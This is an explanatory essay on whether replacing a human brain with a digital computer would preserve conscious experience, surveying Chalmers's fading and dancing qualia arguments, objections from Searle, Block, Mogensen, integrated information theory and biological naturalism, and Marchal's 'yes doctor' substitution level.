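# Replacing a brain with a digital computer in a non-digital, entangled world: would experience be preserved?

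## The thought experiment and what it asks

The brain-replacement thought experiment concerns whether a digital computer could take over the work of a human brain without ending or altering the person's experience. Philosophers have used versions of it since at least the 1970s to test theories of consciousness. The version considered here adds a complication from physics. A digital computer works with discrete symbols, while the world appears to be continuous, obeys quantum mechanics and ties every brain closely to a body and its surroundings. The computer might therefore leave out something the brain had, and that might matter to experience.

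In the thought experiment, a surgeon replaces your brain with a computer. The computer receives the signals that your eyes, ears and skin used to send to your brain, and it sends its own signals down the nerves to your muscles. You get up, go home to the same kitchen and answer questions much as you always have. The question is whether anyone still has the experience of seeing the kitchen.

The best-known version of the thought experiment is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comic story *Where Am I?* (1978). Surgeons move the narrator's brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Engineers also build a computer duplicate of the brain, feed it the same incoming signals, and compare its outputs with the brain's for weeks without finding a mismatch. When the narrator flips a switch that hands his body over to the computer, he notices nothing, even in mid-sentence. He concedes that the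 matching outputs did not prove that the engineers had copied the brain's functional structure. His report that he notices no difference is no better as evidence, because it is one more output, and the engineers built the computer to match outputs. A successful demonstration therefore would not settle whether experience is preserved, so the puzzle needs arguments about what experience depends on.

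### The terms

*Experience* means what it is like to see, hurt or think. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the feeling of a scraped knee, the sight of a colour and the taste of chocolate. This report uses *consciousness* as a synonym. Neither word means intelligence or skill at talking about oneself.

A *digital* system has a limited number of distinct states and moves between them in steps. A digital thermometer, for example, can show 36.6 or 36.7 but nothing in between, whereas the column in a mercury thermometer can stand at any height between two marks, at least in everyday physics. A *digital replacement* is a digital computer, with sensors and effectors (devices that act on nerves, muscles or the world), that takes over the work of all or part of a brain.

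*Emulation* is stricter than imitation. Suppose one calculator adds numbers column by column, carrying digits as a schoolchild does, and another finds each sum in an enormous stored table. Their displays agree, but the table calculator does not emulate the adding one, because different things happen inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for copying brains into software, put the distinction formally. A system has a state *x*, a rule *f* that produces the next state from the present state and the input, and a rule *g* that produces the output:

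*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the first if, when started in a matching state and given the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. To apply the definition, someone has to choose whether *x* describes brain regions, neurons, molecules or something smaller.

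*Functional organisation* is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers specifies it by how many parts there are, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and on the inputs. A thermostat, for example, has a sensor that is either "cold" or "warm" and a switch that is either on or off, and the switch turns on when the sensor reads cold. Both a bending metal strip and a microchip can realise that organisation. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) also requires two fully matching systems to be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as sharing your organisation while you are awake.

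*Functionalism* is the view that experience depends only on functional organisation. If it is true, a silicon system with the organisation that underlies your headache has a headache. Its main rivals are biological theories, which hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. A familiar objection is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, accepts this but adds that a simulated computer really is a computer. The rainstorm example therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether experience depends on what a thing consists of, as wetness does, or on how it is organised, as being a computer does.

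Functionalism alone does not guarantee that a *digital* replacement would work. Campero and colleagues point out that someone can hold that consciousness is a matter of computation and still deny that digital machines can be conscious, because they think the computation has to be analogue, using continuously varying quantities.

### Any experience, the same experience, the same person

People who wonder whether they would "survive" the operation often have several questions in mind at once.

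One question is whether the replacement has any experience at all. If the computer talks about the kitchen but experiences nothing, philosophers call it a case of *absent qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Another question is whether its experience is like yours. The replacement might call a tomato red and sort fruit exactly as you would, yet have the kind of experience on looking at the tomato that you have on looking at the sky. This is a case of *inverted qualia*. An argument that rules out absent qualia need not rule out inverted qualia because, as Chalmers notes, sameness of experience does not follow immediately from its presence.

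Whether the replacement is *you* is a question of personal identity, and the other answers do not settle it. A twin who duplicated you molecule for molecule would have your functional organisation and the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. The same problem arises if the surgeon switches on the computer without removing the brain, because two subjects then have the same memories. Sandberg and Bostrom list producing the right experiences and continuing the original person as separate criteria of success. They decline to examine either and limit their roadmap to goals that engineers could test.

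This report is about whether the replacement has experience and, if so, whether that experience is like the original's. It covers personal identity only where a claim about copying depends on it.

### Where the replacement lives

The operation can take place in quite different settings, and an objection that is serious in one may have no force in another.

In the surgeon's case, the computer sits in the real world. Light, air, blood and gravity go on as before, with whatever continuity and quantum behaviour they have, so no one has to compute them. The computer only has to take in what reaches it and respond correctly and in time. Its inputs can include more than nerve signals. In Dennett's story, the narrator can drink any amount of liquor after his operation without getting drunk, because the radio links carry only nerve signals and alcohol acts on the brain through the blood.

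In a different arrangement, the computer also emulates the surroundings, so the emulated brain receives signals from an emulated body in an emulated room. The mathematician Bruno Marchal assumes that a correct digital substitution at some level of detail would make no difference the person could notice, which he calls the "yes doctor" hypothesis. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) infers from this that approximate surroundings would be enough for a limited time, and that a finer approximation would be enough for longer. The programmer must still decide how much of the continuous world to include.

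This arrangement already exists on a small scale for an insect. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body in a physics simulator. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the model's makers measured from what they assumed. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from a real fly's brain. A machine-learning system predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Whether this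 counts as emulation in the strict sense depends on whether the missing details belong in *x*. The fly's lifelike behaviour settles neither that question nor whether there is anything it is like to be the virtual fly.

In a gradual replacement, the surgeon replaces the brain piece by piece. Chalmers imagines replacing a single neuron with a chip, with tiny transducers that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. When a neighbouring neuron is replaced too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without transducers between them. Chalmers uses this sequence to argue that experience would persist to the end. Gradual replacement may leave the same computer in the same skull as a single operation would, but its intermediate stages are more demanding, because every chip must interact correctly with any living tissue next to it, including through any influence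 that does not travel as an ordinary nerve signal.

### Two senses of "entangled"

In everyday speech, a brain is entangled with its surroundings because each keeps affecting the other. When you turn your head, the scene changes, and the new scene prompts another movement. Hunger, hormones and room temperature also affect this exchange. Below, *coupling* means this mutual influence, which is ordinary cause and effect.

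Two particles are *entangled*, in the physicist's sense, when even the best possible descriptions of each particle separately do not determine the state that quantum theory assigns to the pair, so some facts belong only to the pair. An ordinary pair of gloves is not like this. If one glove is posted to Oslo and the other to Lima, whoever opens the Oslo parcel learns at once which glove is in Lima, because each glove was left-handed or right-handed all along. A full description of each glove would also be a full description of the pair.

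The two senses are easy to confuse because coupling commonly produces entanglement. *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem* (2021) even describes entanglement with the environment as how information passes between systems. The brain of someone looking at a kitchen is therefore entangled with it in both senses. But a replacement must meet different requirements for each. A computer can take over the brain's coupling if it has the right sensors and effectors and reacts as the brain would have. If some influence is missing, like the alcohol in Dennett's story, adding a sensor fixes the problem.

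No sensor can restore the brain's quantum entanglement with the kitchen. The computer will quickly become entangled with its surroundings too, but it will not share the same joint states with them that the brain's atoms did. If experience depended on those joint states, the engineers would need either hardware with the same entanglement or a computation that represented the brain and its surroundings as one quantum system. The computation would help only if representing a joint state could substitute for being in one. *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* (2022) treats it as unknown whether consciousness arises from purely classical processes or also depends on entanglement.

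Campero and colleagues list 14 objections to digital consciousness. They treat coupling between system and environment, analogue processing and quantum properties as separate objections, each at a different level of description. Someone who says that a digital brain could not be conscious because the world is "non-digital and entangled" may be making any of these three objections, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

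### The argument to be tested

The case for thinking that the replacement would preserve experience comes down to three premises.

1. A person's experience depends on some physical facts. Two situations that agree in all of those facts agree in experience.
2. A digital computer can reproduce those facts, or at least the organisation in them that matters to experience.
3. Nothing outside the replaced part matters to experience except through the inputs that reach that part.

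If all three premises are true, a computer has the experience the brain would have had, as long as it reproduces the right facts or organisation and receives the inputs the brain would have received.

Premise 1 is a weaker claim than it may look. It does not require experience to be purely physical, so a dualist can accept it, provided that reliable laws of nature connect the physical facts with experience. Its weak point is the phrase "some physical facts", which does not specify how far the facts extend. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) leaves open whether the physical state behind an experience is a set of neural connections, the whole brain, the body, the planet or the universe. Entanglement adds to the difficulty, because a complete list of facts about the brain alone omits the facts that belong jointly to the brain and what it has interacted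 with. Premise 1 can still hold if the list includes these joint facts, but the other premises must then cover those facts too.

Continuity threatens premise 2 most directly. A quantity with endlessly many decimal places does not fit into a finite memory, so a digital computer must round it off, which matters if experience depends on the discarded digits. Functionalists answer that only the organisation has to carry over, which makes the premise easier to satisfy, though this helps only those who accept functionalism. Some neurons might also do things that no algorithm can compute. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic duplicate would then be impossible, but assumes for the sake of argument that no neurons do this. Scanning faces a separate obstacle, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and engineers who cannot read a state cannot load it into a machine. As for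 computing, Sandberg and Bostrom think that a full quantum simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly suffice even if consciousness depends on quantum effects.

Their simulation stops at the edge of the brain, though, so it relies on premise 3. Coupling poses a minor problem for that premise if engineers overlook an input, since they can add it. The problem is more serious if experience depends partly on the interaction between organism and surroundings, which premise 3 treats only as a supply of signals. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each takes to be critical, gives such views a separate organism-environment level. On such a view, a computer in your skull that moves your body about your kitchen might preserve your experience better than a more exact emulation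 confined to a crude virtual room. If experience depended on entanglement with the surroundings, the premise would fail outright, because a joint state with the kitchen is not an input and does not arrive through any channel.

Someone who wants to keep the conclusion can enlarge the replaced part until it includes everything that matters. Marchal uses the term "generalised brain" for whatever a computer would have to emulate for the person to survive, and he allows that it might be the whole Milky Way. Premise 3 would then be safe, because nothing relevant would remain outside the replaced part, but Premise 2 would have to hold for the whole galaxy.

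## Whether functionally equivalent parts preserve experience

Premise 2 is easier to defend if experience depends only on functional organisation, and Chalmers gives two arguments that it does. In both, he imagines replacing the brain gradually and asks what would happen to the person's experience along the way.

Chalmers defends a principle he calls *organisational invariance*, which says that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences of exactly the same kind. The organisation must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do and say. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough and a coarser one might be. Below, a *functional duplicate* of a person is a system that fully matches the person's organisation at such a level of detail.

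Earlier debate about the principle consisted largely of competing intuitions. The philosopher Ned Block argued that the population of China could in principle be organised like a brain, with people in place of neurons, and found it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. John Searle, another critic of functionalism, made the same point about water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. He therefore looks for cases where denying the principle leads to a more definite problem.

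### Fading qualia

Suppose you are at a basketball game. The players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is shouting and you have a throbbing headache. Suppose also that a silicon functional duplicate of you, which Chalmers calls Robot, could sit in the same seat, cheer at the same moments and complain of the same headache while experiencing nothing. Between you and Robot lies a series of possible systems, each with one neuron fewer and one chip more than the last, and all with your organisation. The argument is:

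1. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere in the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
2. It does not vanish suddenly.
3. It does not fade gradually.
4. Robot therefore has experience.

Chalmers defends premise 2 by arguing that if experience vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could end a whole field of vivid experience. Someone could then turn that experience on and off by switching between the neuron and the chip that replaces it. Any threshold, such as half or a quarter of the neurons, would be arbitrary, and the laws connecting brains with experience would contain a jump unlike anything in the known fundamental laws.

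Some philosophers have tried to make a sudden loss more believable. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, who let the vividness of experience, *H*, change over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. As *L* falls, *H* can stay at a high steady value until *L* reaches −1/4. Below that, the only steady value is zero, so losing one more neuron makes experience collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that *H* still passes through every value on its way down. The collapse is therefore a fade, though if it were quick it would leave little time for the prolonged error that Chalmers finds so implausible in a gradual one.

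Chalmers uses that error to support premise 3. He considers a system halfway along the series, which he calls Joe. If experience fades, Joe might see tepid pink where you see bright red, hear a distant rumble where you hear a roar, and feel a twinge where you have a headache. But Joe has your functional organisation, so he says what you say, exclaiming over the bright uniforms and grumbling about the noise. If functional organisation determines belief, he even believes that his experience is vivid. Joe would then be conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

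Chalmers finds this hard to accept because, in every familiar case, conscious beings who can think about their experience are roughly right about it unless something distracts them or impairs their reasoning. Experience does fade as you fall asleep, but your functioning changes too, and you stop believing that you are wide awake.

Chalmers's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes one grain of sand at a time and "proves" that a single grain is still a heap, but his reasoning is different. He allows that there could be a smooth range of cases between full experience and none, and objects only to what someone in the middle would have to be like.

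### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument works, it does not rule out inverted qualia. The systems between you and an inverted Robot could have intermediate colour experiences without being wrong about how vivid or varied those experiences were. Chalmers therefore uses a different argument:

1. Suppose that when you both look at a red apple, your silicon duplicate has a blue experience where you have a red one.
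2. Divide the series between you into ten equal stages. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so somewhere two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, say that you are one of them and that the other is called Bill.
3. A surgeon installs in your head a copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from you. It serves as a backup to your own neural circuit, and a switch determines which of the two is in use.
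4. Flipping the switch makes you relevantly the same as Bill, so your experience of the apple changes from red to blue. Flipping it back restores the red.
5. Your functional organisation is the same in either position, so you notice nothing, however closely you attend and however often the surgeon flips the switch.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change. The supposition is therefore false.

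Installing the backup should not affect your experience, because the circuit plays no part in your thinking until someone flips the switch. The switch replaces no more than a tenth of your brain because, if it replaced half, an opponent could say that flipping it created a new person with no earlier experience to compare with the present one.

The same method can also be used against absent qualia, with experience alternating between vivid and faint. In 1995 Chalmers thought this argument was stronger than the fading argument, because the change happens all at once while the subject is paying attention. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers had come to think the fading argument was stronger.

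Chalmers admits that his argument has some gaps. A shift from dark red to a slightly darker red could pass unnoticed, and so could an inversion at the edge of your visual field while you attended to something else. You could not exchange circuits with a duplicate that ran much faster or slower than you, although you could with a version adjusted to your speed. He thinks it would be odd if experience depended on material only in these cases.

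### What the arguments hold fixed

Chalmers concludes that by far the most plausible hypothesis is that replacing neurons preserves both the presence and the character of experience, provided functional organisation is preserved. His claim is about the actual laws of nature. He allows that a duplicate without experience is logically possible, and a dualist can accept his conclusion.

The conclusion also applies only if the chips preserve the organisation. If no silicon device could do a neuron's job, the principle would still be true, but it would not help someone hoping to survive as a computer.

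Throughout the series, the system stays connected to a body, receiving sensory signals and producing movements, and you, Joe and Robot all watch the same game. In the dancing case the history is the same too, because the surgeon flips the switch in a single person. The arguments therefore concern whether the brain's material matters when everything outside the brain stays the same. They don't directly support premise 3, and someone who thinks experience depends partly on a person's history or surroundings could accept most of what Chalmers says about chips.

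### Whether a rational person could fail to notice

Both arguments rely on the claim that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described how experience might fade without any such mistake. As silicon replaces more of your brain, your field of experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice, outside your control, say that you see a red object. Eventually your experience disappears, while your behaviour stays the same.

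In this scenario, you know exactly what is happening but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in your brain could produce the new thoughts. Panic, amazement and the belief that you are going blind would have to involve some process, even if they never affected your behaviour. But your remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle does not think that the chips are having the thoughts. Only a mind independent of the brain's workings could have them. This reply seems right, and it leaves defenders of fading with the case of Joe, who is mistaken and doesn't know it.

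Searle also considered that the operation might paralyse you. That outcome would not count for or against the principle, because the chips would have failed to preserve your organisation. Cuda (1985) had earlier argued against Searle's requirement that a conscious organism consist of the right material, without claiming that functionalism is true.

Block accepts that someone like Joe is possible. People with Anton syndrome, a form of blindness denial, insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these people have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe, as your functional duplicate, reasons as well as you do. According to Mogensen, Block objects that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection gets his experience entirely wrong, it is natural to say that it is malfunctioning, whatever his functional organisation. Chalmers can deny this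 only by assuming that malfunction depends solely on functional organisation.

The dancing qualia argument has a similar weakness. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) imagines that the switch doesn't change what the back of the brain sends to the front. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience in that case. Some neuroscientists hold views that fit this suggestion. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, local activity in visual areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience even if the information isn't available for report.

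Chalmers warns that anyone who accepts unnoticed changes in experience will have trouble trusting introspection. The molecules in your brain move and change constantly while its functions stay steady. If material details affect experience, the colours you see may be changing now without your noticing. A biological theorist can reply that these changes happen within living tissue, and that only replacing the tissue matters. Chalmers thinks the functional level is the only principled place to draw a line, but that is the claim the biological theorist disputes.

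An experiment wouldn't help settle whether experience changes. Chalmers says that if someone installed the switch in his head, he would report an unbroken experience of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But his organisation guarantees that report whether or not his experience changes. Everyday evidence that people are right about their experience is also limited, because it all comes from people whose brains are entirely living tissue.

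### A brain with no sharp boundary

Mogensen tries to answer the fading argument without supposing that anyone conscious is badly wrong about their experience. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear liquid that people can drink. Here, *E* is your experience of the game, and *N* is the brain-wide pattern of activity that constitutes it.

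As chips replace neurons, the form of the activity stays the same and only the material changes. There is no exact proportion of chips at which the mixture stops being a brain, so in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether the activity is *brain* activity, and therefore whether *N* is present. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

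Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe has *E*, and he definitely has no other experience, such as a pale pink one. There is therefore no fact about whether he is conscious, so he is not a conscious person with false beliefs about a faded experience. Nor does experience vanish suddenly, because there is no neuron of which it is true that replacing it removed *E*. The statement that *E* is present becomes a little less true with each chip. Joe may insist that he is definitely conscious, but this conflicts with no known regularity, since nobody has observed how accurate borderline cases are about themselves.

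Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that humans evolved gradually from single-celled organisms, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe. He adds that the term "brain activity" is plainly vague, so insisting that consciousness has no borderline cases comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

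Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, a single neuron would make the difference, and vivid experience would end abruptly. Mogensen thinks even this is tolerable. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time until nothing shows on the page, the writing grows fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright as long as the sentence can be read. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might deteriorate while the colours it presents stay vivid until the end.

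Mogensen's reply is most vulnerable if the surgeon first replaces every neuron that encodes visual information and then stops. If the rest of your experience depends on brain activity that is still in place, you should now be conscious but blind, and unaware of your blindness. Mogensen avoids this result with *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the intact areas would produce hearing or pain only as part of an overall pattern that still counted as brain activity. If it were indeterminate whether the pattern still counted, all of your experience would be indeterminate together.

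Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it, so he would find it hard to reject this step. Opponents of holism often favour local theories like Lamme's, but these cast doubt on the reliability of introspection, which weakens the fading argument in another way. Mogensen grants that there may be a way to avoid both difficulties.

His reply shows that someone who already believes experience is brain activity can keep that belief without accepting Joe. It gives no independent reason to think neural tissue matters. It also offers little help to anyone who believes chips would invert experience, since both ends of that series are definitely conscious.

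### Whether a chip could match a neuron

Others deny that the series could exist. *Digital people*, a newsletter post on whether simulated humans would be conscious, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the thought experiment relies on an outdated picture of neurons as switches. Neurons are living cells. Small molecules diffuse between them, blood flow affects them, and gene regulation alters their activity. As chips replaced them, he argues, the person's internal workings and behaviour would change more and more. Joe would then not be your functional duplicate, so the oddness of supposing that he was wrong about his experience would not show that functionally equivalent parts preserve experience.

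Godfrey-Smith accepts that a nonbiological material might support experience if it did everything living tissue does, so he is not claiming that living tissue has a special power apart from what it does. But he thinks the usual candidates, such as silicon, would not do the same things.

The natural reply is that a chip has to reproduce only those influences of a neuron that affect what the rest of the system does. Its weight and colour, for example, can differ. Chalmers's chips already handle chemical signals, and he says that if glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) play a role, engineers must replace them too. If a neuron's electric field affects its neighbours, the chip must produce a suitable field. If the neuron's metabolism alters the local blood supply, the chip must do that too, at least while living cells nearby depend on it.

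This reply works as long as engineers can separate the influences that matter from those that do not. If nearly all of the cell's chemistry matters, a working substitute might have to be something close to a living cell. Some of these processes also vary continuously, which is a further problem for a digital device.

Instead of putting chips in the skull, one could simulate the whole brain, including the molecules and the blood. Godfrey-Smith grants that this is possible in principle. But *Digital people* points out that it is then hard to construct the gradual transition from brain to simulation that the fading argument needs. The post turns instead to an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky. A simulated copy of you would reason as you do, from the same facts, and conclude that it was conscious, so you would have no rational basis for thinking it wrong. A critic can reply that your own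 experience is one of the facts you reason from, and that the argument has to show that the copy shares it, since the copy would conclude that it was conscious whether or not it was.

### Integrated information and the physical computer

Supporters of *integrated information theory* accept that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does, but they deny that it would be conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory, and Christof Koch is another prominent advocate. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far a physical system's parts depend on the whole while keeping distinct roles. According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is above zero and no part of it has a higher Φ.

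Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses two simple systems to explain what the theory implies for computers. One has a positive Φ because it contains feedback, so what it does next depends on its own internal state. The other produces the same outputs with more components, but its Φ is zero because signals pass through it in only one direction. The example does not contradict Chalmers's principle, because the two systems' parts differ in number and arrangement, so they are not functional duplicates in his sense.

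The conflict arises with a simulated brain. A real brain is full of feedback connections, but in a conventional computer each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the machine, whatever program is running. Tononi and Koch therefore expect the computer to break up into many small systems, each with a very low Φ. They conclude that a computer simulating every neuron and synapse would experience nothing, even if it reproduced the person's behaviour perfectly.

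This objection need not apply to chips wired together just as the neurons were, because the physical feedback would remain. It applies when a conventional computer replaces the neurons and represents their connections in its memory. Chalmers thinks his argument covers this case too. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and then gradually taking over one another's tasks, with written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He argues that the experience survives if the same pattern of causes holds among the marks on paper. Tononi and Koch think experience depends instead on the physical structure that carries out the work.

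Shanahan uses gradual replacement to challenge integrated information theory. In his scenario, microscopic robots send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. Once the computer has taken over two connected neurons, it also takes over their connection, so the physical feedback gradually disappears. According to the theory, Φ falls and experience fades while behaviour stays the same.

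Shanahan imagines fully replacing Tononi's brain with a digital computer without his knowledge. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious. When shown that a computer is producing everything he says, he could reject the evidence, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because the real Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he cannot doubt.

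Tononi and Koch can reply that the twin is mistaken. Shanahan then asks what makes Tononi's certainty any better. Nobody claims to be conscious because they have measured their Φ. Chains of causes with the same organisation lead Tononi and the twin to say that they are conscious, and the value of Φ plays no part in this. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who accepts the theory and also treats knowledge of their own consciousness as certain. But Shanahan does not present his argument as a proof of functionalism, and he admits that functionalists have a similar problem, because people cannot inspect their own functional organisation either.

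Shanahan also describes a bet in which Tononi receives $10,000 if he lets someone convert him into the digital twin, torture the twin, erase the memory and restore his biological brain. If the theory is right, nobody suffers. Shanahan doubts that any supporter would accept. A refusal would show that the supporter was not certain of the theory, but someone who thinks it is probably true could still reasonably refuse even a small risk of torture.

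### Life as a condition for experience

*Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. Its supporters include the neuroscientist Anil Seth. *Position* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) summarises his 2024 work as tying consciousness to the precarious process of staying alive. It also cites Seth, along with a 2025 paper by Milinkovic and Aru, for the idea that biological computation is "mortal" and "scale-inseparable". This means that what a brain computes can't be separated from the metabolism that carries it out, unlike a program, which can be moved from one computer to another.

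This idea could count against digital replacement in two ways. Metabolism might matter because it changes what the brain does, in which case the objection is like Godfrey-Smith's and a sufficiently detailed simulation would overcome it. Or metabolism might matter in itself, even if a machine reproduced all of its effects on the brain's activity. Seth's supporters would then have to explain Joe's case. They could follow Block in accepting that introspection can fail, or Mogensen in treating Joe's consciousness as indeterminate.

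Bekkers and Ciaunica take the second course on non-physicalist grounds. In their *biological idealism*, experience is fundamental, and a living body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. They compare a subject to a whirlpool, which differs from the surrounding water only because it keeps itself going. The physical sign of a subject is *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. They would accept a silicon system that built and maintained itself in this way as a candidate for consciousness, but a chip that merely does a neuron's job takes no part in the process. They argue that as chips replace neurons, experience fades while behaviour stays unchanged. The person's thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign, as they do in depersonalisation, until no experience is left.

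Bekkers and Ciaunica present the replacement argument as an induction, in which one chip makes no difference and so a whole brain of chips makes none. Chalmers's version is not an induction, and his reply to Searle applies to their description of fading. If your thoughts begin to feel foreign, something new is happening in your mind, even though your remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. Bekkers and Ciaunica could say that the loss of living tissue is itself the relevant change, but they would then have to explain why that loss produces a feeling of foreignness that never affects what the person says.

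Their proposed test has the same problem. They write that if someone's behaviour and self-reports did not change after complete replacement, this would count against their view. But they also predict that replacement will perfectly preserve behaviour, and self-reports are a kind of behaviour. Their view therefore implies the same result that they say would count against it.

They cite artificial limbs as partial evidence. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees experience a vivid phantom limb, and one prosthesis user described "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Artificial limbs work better, and produce more natural brain activity, when surgeons reconnect nerves to living muscle and skin. But an ordinary artificial limb does not send the brain the same signals as the original limb, and its users can say it feels wrong. In the replacement argument, the signals are identical and nobody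 reports a difference, so the evidence from limbs fits a functionalist account equally well.

### What philosophers think about digital replacement

In late 2020, roughly 1,000 academic philosophers answered a related question in the PhilPapers Survey. The question, as given in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of those who answered, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 per cent chose "survival" and 18.4 per cent gave another answer.

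The question is about survival, not experience, so someone can answer "death" while believing that the emulation would have rich experiences. Many philosophers do seem to separate the two issues. In the same survey, 40.1 per cent answered "death" to a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, although few philosophers would deny experience to a rebuilt human body. The higher figure for uploading may reflect doubts about digital experience, but different groups of philosophers answered the two questions.

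Functionalism was the most popular of the survey's listed views on consciousness, with 33 per cent, ahead of dualism with 22 per cent. On a separate question, 39.2 per cent of respondents accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8 per cent rejected this.

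## How much must be copied: the substitution level

Chalmers imagines replacing neurons while everything outside the skull stays the same. Anyone planning a real replacement would have to decide how finely to copy the brain and whether to copy anything else. Marchal leaves both decisions open. He concludes that if any digital replacement can preserve a person's experience, the world that person observes cannot be a digital machine.

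### Saying yes to the doctor

Suppose you have terminal brain cancer and a doctor offers you an artificial brain. In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) describes increasingly detailed offers. The first is a computer program that starts from the strengths of your synapses. If you refuse, the doctor offers to emulate the chemical and electrical properties of every atom in your brain, and then to simulate the particles inside the atoms using quantum mechanics. Anyone who would accept one of these offers accepts the "yes doctor" hypothesis.

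Marchal defines it as the assumption that there is a level of description of my parts at which, after a functionally correct digital substitution, "I would not be aware of any experiential change". He calls this level the *substitution level*. "My parts" are the parts of whatever I take myself to be, which might include more than a brain. If one level is detailed enough, any finer level is too, so a cautious doctor could copy in more detail than necessary.

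The literal definition is too weak for Marchal's purposes. A replacement with no experience would not be aware of any change, and the dancing qualia argument left some doubt about whether people would notice every change in their experience. Marchal needs the stronger assumption that the person survives and their experience continues as before.

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) suggests that a person functions too reliably to depend on extremely fine details, so there should be a substitution level at which a finite amount of information captures everything that matters about them, including their experience. Müller offers this as an intuition and acknowledges that others dispute it. It is more convincing for behaviour than for experience. A brain that keeps working while its molecules jostle must be insensitive to most of that jostling, but only a functionalist can infer that experience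 is equally insensitive.

Marchal also holds that nobody can know which level is the right one. One reason is that the patient's report of success is not evidence, as in Dennett's story. Another comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a consistent machine capable of enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Marchal says there is a consensus that these theorems can be used to show that, if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which machines we are. This limits what people can prove about themselves, but a doctor can still collect evidence and make a sensible bet. Marchal describes the doctor as betting on a level.

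### The generalised brain

The substitution level is how finely the doctor copies, but the doctor must also decide how much to copy. At the same neuron-by-neuron level, for example, the doctor could copy the brain alone or the brain and spinal cord. Whatever needs to be copied is the generalised brain. Marchal first assumes that this is the organ in the skull, which makes the early steps easier to follow, and later drops the assumption. He allows that it could even be the entire universe, provided that a computer could emulate the universe perfectly.

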